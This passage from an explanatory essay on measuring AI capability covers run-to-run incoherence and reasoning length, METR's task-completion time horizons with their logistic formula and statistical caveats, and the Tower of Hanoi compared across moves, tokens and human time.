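More reasoning can also make failures less predictable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from mistakes that recur in every run. Suppose a model writes a program ten times, and each version has to pass the same test. If all ten fail, the incoherence is zero. If five fail, half of the average squared error comes from variation, so the incoherence is 50 percent. For SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, the researchers recorded which tests the code passed in each run.

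Incoherence rose clearly with a question's average reasoning length. Difficulty could explain that pattern, so a second analysis compared runs of the same task under the same budget. Runs in which a model happened to reason longer were again more incoherent, both for frontier models and for the open Qwen3 family.

Difficulty can't explain this second result, since the task was the same, but the result still doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence. A model that makes an early mistake may write more as it tries to recover, in which case the mistake causes the extra length. Giving models a larger reasoning budget is a better test of cause, and in the same paper it made them slightly less incoherent.

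Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles suggest that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the size of the problem. With one to four disks, Claude often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven, its later solutions were somewhat better than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none of its solutions were right.

### Human time

The third measure is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task, which doesn't depend on the model. METR, the organisation that investigated the communicating OpenAI agents, ranks tasks this way. It defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts.

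METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, a curve of this kind has the form

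probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

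In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The update also includes tasks that are harder to score. Models are improving on these too, but they remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

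### An order without a finite set

The time a person needs for a task stays the same when a model is retrained, whereas reasoning length and the probability of a reply change. Testers can therefore use human time to compare models from different years on one scale. Models also succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

The time a task takes people is only an approximate guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

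Tasks of similar length also differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon thus doesn't mean that a model can reliably complete every two-hour task, or even every ten-minute one.

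The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced the larger collection of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this reanalysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model.

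A more basic defect of human time as a scope is that infinitely many tasks take a person at most an hour, since a task may involve any program, data set or instructions. Limiting the length of the files would make the number finite but still astronomically large, like the number of prompts. Nobody can compute from a task's description whether it takes at most an hour, so somebody has to try it or guess.

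METR's collection is therefore a sample. According to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions, it has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and the result depends heavily on which types of task happen to be common at a given length. The Clopper–Pearson intervals that Wang and colleagues used for conversations wouldn't remove this problem, because the intervals require random draws from a stated set, and nobody has a list of all one-hour tasks to draw from.

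High reliability also takes many trials to establish. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, a tester would need 299 successes in a row. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

Human time doesn't add up across tasks the way tokens or moves do. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. In the long tasks it wants to measure, such as debugging a complicated system, each step depends on earlier ones. A token limit treats both cases the same, because 1,000 unrelated problems can use as many tokens as one long chain of reasoning.

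### One puzzle under all three measures

The Tower of Hanoi shows how much the measures can differ. The figures below use Lawsen's ten tokens per move and assume a person makes one move per second.

| Measure | Ten disks | Twenty disks |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size | 10 disks | 20 disks |
| Moves | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Tokens to list the moves | about 10,000 | about 10 million |
| Reasoning length | known only after a run | known only after a run |
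| Human time, moving the disks | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Human time, writing a program | a few minutes | a few minutes |

The twenty-disk puzzle is small when measured by number of disks, since it is only the twentieth in a list with one puzzle per size. Its written solution, however, is too long for most context windows. The length of the reasoning could be almost anything, because one model may recall the standard method at once, another may try to work through the moves, and a third may give up early. Solving the puzzle by hand would take a person longer than any task in METR's earlier collection, but with a computer it would be among the shortest. A programmer needs no more time for twenty disks than for ten, since only one number in the program changes.
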